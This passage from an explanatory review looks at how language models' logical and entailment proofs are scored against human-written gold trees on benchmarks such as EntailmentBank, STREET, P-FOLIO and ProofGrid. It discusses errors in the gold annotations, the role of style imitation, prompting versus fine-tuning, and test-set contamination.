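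The algebra example is worse because its gold solution is wrong. The problem is to convert the speed of birds flying at 900 kilometres per hour to miles per minute, taking a kilometre as 0.6 miles. The solution correctly converts the speed to 540 miles per hour, but then multiplies by 60 instead of dividing and gives the answer as 32,400. The right answer is 9, which isn't among the options. A model that reasons correctly would therefore get no credit for either the answer or the graph. The annotators took this solution from an older dataset and only added the links.

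In the logic puzzle, four boys and three girls have to use five lockers, with one or two children in each. A shared locker must have one boy and one girl. Juan must share, Rachel can't, and Nita's locker can't be next to Trisha's. The question is which children must share.

The gold graph gives the right answer: Juan, Nita and Trisha. But it derives the list from just two premises, that Juan must share and that Nita's locker isn't next to Trisha's. These don't establish that either girl shares a locker. A valid argument would go as follows:

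1. Seven children in five lockers means that exactly two lockers have two children.
2. Each of those lockers has one girl, so two girls share.
3. Rachel can't share, so the two girls are Nita and Trisha.
4. Juan must share, which completes the list.

A model that wrote this argument would fail to match the gold graph because its reasoning was better than the graph's. Three examples are too few to show how common such errors in the gold graphs are, but they make it unsafe to treat a mismatch as evidence of hallucination.

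### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from the 42 arithmetic problems that GPT-4 answered correctly but with a graph that didn't match the gold graph. A program could recompute each calculation and check that every number in a step comes from the premises it cites. Two people could then judge whether each step follows, without seeing the gold graph. If most of the 42 contained invented numbers or unsupported steps, Chen and colleagues would be right.

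If 38 of the 42 were valid, and the five matching graphs were too, 43 of GPT-4's 50 proofs (86%) would be valid, although its graph score was 10%. The small sample would leave some uncertainty about the 86%, but not enough to make 10% plausible.

A human baseline would also help. If other experts solved the same 50 problems and only a tenth of their graphs matched, GPT-4's score would be normal for a competent solver. Ribeiro and colleagues have such a baseline for graph similarity. When GPT-3 and T5 answered the school arithmetic problems correctly, their graphs compared well with those the experts wrote.

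Splitting a step, citing an extra premise and making a false claim all produce a graph score of 0, but only the false claim is a sign of hallucination. Ribeiro and colleagues found one clear sign of it in the older models, where, in about 28% of the wrong algebra solutions they read, the last step gave an answer that didn't follow from its own equation. Counting such steps among GPT-4's unmatched graphs would be much more informative than counting mismatches.

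### Prompts that show the model a proof's structure

Worked examples can teach a prompted model how annotators arrange their proofs. Zheng, Malon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exploring the Role of Reasoning Structures for Constructing Proofs* with GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview) and Meta's open model Llama-3-70B. They left out EntailmentBank's one-step trees, which are the easiest to match.

Their system works in rounds:

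1. The model guesses the shape of the proof, and a program finds three worked examples with similar shapes and content.
2. The model picks out the sentences it is likely to need.
3. It proposes several next steps and rates how likely each is to lead to the hypothesis.
4. The system sets aside steps that build directly on the newest conclusion, which encourages the model to start other branches of the tree.
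5. The model states what is still missing, and this guides the next round.

The table below compares the system with plain chain-of-thought prompting. The scores are step F1, so they give partial credit.

| Test | Source of the gold proofs | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, full system | Llama-3-70B, plain prompt | Llama-3-70B, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | Experts | 12.8% | 18.1% | 12.0% | 17.0% |
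| AR-LSAT | Experts | 7.8% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| PrOntoQA | A program | 80.6% | 82.6% | 79.4% | 81.7% |

Both models scored over four times as high on PrOntoQA's program-generated proofs as on the expert-written ones. PrOntoQA's problems are simpler, and many of its proofs are plain chains with one obvious order. The program also makes every step the same size, so a model can learn the pattern from a few examples. A score of 80% on this kind of test is weak evidence of how a model would do on expert-written trees.

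GPT-4 reproduced every step of the gold tree for 7.1% of the EntailmentBank questions with the full system, compared with 3.0% with the plain prompt. This measure ignores any extra steps the model adds, so it is more lenient than AllCorrect in that respect.

GPT-4 also chose leaves poorly, with an F1 of 29.5% for the plain prompt and 35.5% for the full system. These scores are strangely low, because the 25 sentences in the examples that Zheng and colleagues print include all the gold leaves, as in Task 2. On that task, the 2021 T5 model's leaf F1 never fell below 76%, even for the largest trees. GPT-4 may have been bad at the task, or something else about the set-up may have lowered its scores. Either way, its scores in this study aren't comparable with those from Chen and colleagues.

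The choice of worked examples clearly affected GPT-4's scores. In a version of the system without the fourth step, its step F1 was 13.4% with examples on similar topics and 17.4% with examples of similar shape. Step F1 rose to 21.5% when the researchers chose examples to match the actual shape of the gold tree, which would be hidden in a real test. Zheng and colleagues observed that the model tends to copy the structure of the example proofs, and they attribute the improvement to this.

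Copying the structure of an example proof can also improve the argument. One hypothesis GPT-4 had to prove was that wood boards are a building material made of a renewable natural resource. After an example with a short proof on a similar topic, it used three facts: wood is a renewable resource, renewable resources are natural resources, and wood boards can be used to build houses. After an example whose proof had two branches, it added that wood boards are made of wood, a house is a building, and building materials are used to build buildings.

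The second proof matches the gold tree. The first leaves out facts that any reader knows, so a lenient judge might accept it, but one who considered only the stated premises would not. The example proof showed GPT-4 how much common knowledge to write down, which is partly a matter of style and partly of validity.

### Human-written proofs in strict logic

The best evidence on how often GPT-4's proofs were valid comes from *P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024), which has a stricter standard for proofs than EntailmentBank. It contains 1,430 proofs that six students with training in formal logic wrote for FOLIO, an existing set of logic problems in ordinary English. Each problem asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. Every step of a proof uses one or two premises and names the rule that justifies it. The students checked one another's work in pairs.

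GPT-4 (again the January 2024 version) got 65.2% of the answers right when it reasoned before answering and saw no examples. Yu and colleagues read all its proofs and found faulty reasoning in 10.7% of those with the right answer. That leaves 58.2% of all the problems with both a right answer and a sound proof. In some of the faulty proofs, the model lost track of a long argument, and in others it relied on common sense instead of working through every step.

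About 70% of GPT-4's wrong answers came from failing to put together the right chain of reasoning for a complex problem, and only 10% came from a wrong inference at some step. The model often answered "uncertain" because it had missed an intermediate conclusion.

Accuracy also fell as the human proofs got longer. GPT-4 correctly answered most questions with proofs of up to five steps, about half of those with six to ten, and none with 16 or more. These scores are for final answers, so the drop can't be due to graders rejecting valid proofs that differ from the human ones.

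One of the human proofs shows how different two valid arguments can be. The premises are:

1. No mansion house is in an urban area.
2. Every skyscraper is in an urban area.
3. Creepy haunted houses are all mansion houses.
4. Any building that is terrifying on Halloween is a creepy haunted house.
5. The LaLaurie House is either creepy and haunted or terrifying on Halloween.

The task is to judge the claim that if the house is either a skyscraper or a creepy haunted house, then it isn't a mansion house. The claim is false. The annotator's proof of this has 13 printed steps, but a much shorter one works just as well. By premises 4 and 5, the house is a creepy haunted house. It is therefore a mansion house, so it isn't in an urban area and can't be a skyscraper. This makes the "if" part of the claim true and the "then" part false.

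The annotator's proof also has a small error, because two steps cite each other's premises. Swapping the premises fixes the argument, but a strict checker would reject both steps as written.

Because a valid proof could take a different route from the human one, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the two followed a similar path, rather than comparing steps by their labels. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt followed a similar path. GPT-4 solved 55.3% of the problems with one attempt and 66.9% with twenty.

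The figure for one attempt is close to the 58.2% that people judged sound, so comparing the general route seems to penalise valid proofs much less than comparing exact steps. But the two figures may cover different proofs, and GPT-4 was judging its own work. The paper lists GPT-4's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, as 0. If that applied here, the twenty attempts would have been nearly identical, and more varied ones might have matched more often.

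Even a careful study can mislabel a problem. Yu and colleagues present one of GPT-4's answers as a typical failure. The conclusion, that Kate has not taken a selfie at a basilica, is labelled "true", but GPT-4 answered "uncertain". GPT-4 is right given the premises as printed, because Kate could have taken the selfie, left the United States and never visited Barcelona without contradicting any of them. One premise is that everyone who has taken this selfie has visited Madrid. The label would be correct if "Madrid" were replaced with "Barcelona", where the basilica is, so the mistake may be a misprint.

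### Results from 2026

The GPT-4 versions in these studies are from November 2023 and January 2024, so their scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do on expert-written trees. Newer studies test other models, but they address somewhat different questions.

Gupta (2026), in *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, compared prompting with fine-tuning (further training on the task) as ways to get models to write EntailmentBank trees. Gupta tested a range of prompting strategies on several models. For fine-tuning, Gupta extended the training data, tried presenting examples in a planned order and used a form of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model beat every prompting strategy on several measures of structure and meaning.

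The result agrees with SEER's small lead over GPT-4 and is ambiguous in the same way. Training on gold trees can improve a model's reasoning, but it also teaches the model how large the annotators make a step and which facts they state. Better reasoning and closer imitation of the annotators both raise the model's score when its trees are compared with gold trees.

ProofGrid avoids the problem by accepting any valid proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on 15 tasks, including writing proofs, checking them and filling in missing parts. The proofs are in simple formal languages, mostly one that a model can learn from a short prompt. A program checks each step, ignores minor notation errors and finds the first real error.

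Models that scored about the same on ordinary maths questions scored differently on proof writing. The models in the table are from 2025, and newer ones have since scored higher.

| Model | Right answers on MATH 500 | Valid proofs on an easier ProofGrid task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, although o4-mini had slightly outscored o3 on a 2025 maths contest. Differences in style can't explain these gaps, because the program doesn't compare a proof with anyone else's. However, a model has to follow an unfamiliar notation exactly, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that some models planned proofs well but made mistakes carrying them out.

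Models also often wrote invalid steps in longer proofs that they rejected when they saw the same inference by itself. Having a model check each step separately might catch some of these mistakes.

ProofGrid's problems consist of abstract symbols, so its scores can't substitute for scores on expert-written explanations. The same is true of the results on *LogicGraph*, where 90% of Gemini 3 Pro's proofs were valid.

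### How much of the advantage is style

Scores that don't depend on matching a tree can be used to partly test whether fine-tuned models reason better or just imitate annotators. Chen and colleagues had SEER and GPT-4 pick a valid explanation from several candidates, using two sets of one-step explanations that people had already rated. SEER wasn't trained on either set. On one set, SEER's first choice was valid 60.3% of the time, compared with 54.0% for GPT-4. On the other, GPT-4 scored higher, with 85.4% to SEER's 77.5%. SEER's advantage on the trees didn't carry over consistently to recognising valid steps.

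Training on human proofs can still teach a model more than style. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, a small open model, on FOLIO's problems, once with only the answers and once with the human proofs as well. Adding the proofs raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 76.3% on FOLIO and by 2.8 to 5.9 points on three other logic tests. These scores measure only final answers, so copying an annotator's habits wouldn't improve them directly.

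Examples in the prompt also affect both reasoning and wording. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of worked proofs from none to 60, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 65.2% to 80.6%, and a measure of how closely its wording followed the human proofs rose from 61.5 to 78.1 out of 100. A score based on matching the human proofs would therefore have reflected both the better reasoning and the closer wording.

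A fairer comparison would give the prompted model the annotators' rules and several examples, without restricting the size of its steps. Experts would then judge a sample of unmatched trees from both models without knowing which model wrote them. Some disagreement would remain about which trees are acceptable. When Chen and colleagues read 50 of SEER's unmatched trees on Task 2, they classed only 10% as valid. But they counted about four others as errors because SEER had combined the right leaves in a different order, and some such rearrangements are valid.

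### Public test data in training sets

EntailmentBank's test trees have been public since 2021. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of internet text, so a newer model's training data may include the test trees, a problem called contamination. The 2021 baseline uses T5, which is older than EntailmentBank, so its pretraining data can't include the test trees, although the school science questions behind them were already public.

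GPT-4 probably hadn't memorised many of the trees. If it was given the same sentences as SEER, it had all the gold leaves for about half of the Task 3 questions. It chose exactly the right leaves for only 12% to 13% of all questions, and a model that could reproduce the trees would have done much better. The same can't be assumed of later models, which have had more time and more copies of the data to learn from.

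Answers are easier to memorise than trees, because a question and its answer can appear in many places. The school arithmetic problems in STREET had been public with full solutions since 2021, so GPT-4 may have recalled some of its right answers. It probably didn't recite the solutions word for word, because the gold graphs use those same solutions and its steps would have matched them more often. A simple test for memorisation would be to change the names and numbers in the problems. A model that can reason should do about as well on the new versions, so a lower score would suggest that it had relied on memory.

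The clearest way to test whether a model has memorised entailment trees is to write new ones. At 20 minutes per tree, 100 would take about 33 hours, which most research groups could manage. The writers would follow EntailmentBank's rules and keep the trees private until after the test. Researchers would then compare the model's score on the new trees with its score on 100 old trees of the same sizes. With samples this small, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 points, so the comparison would detect only heavy memorisation. Detecting a five-point gap would take several hundred new trees.
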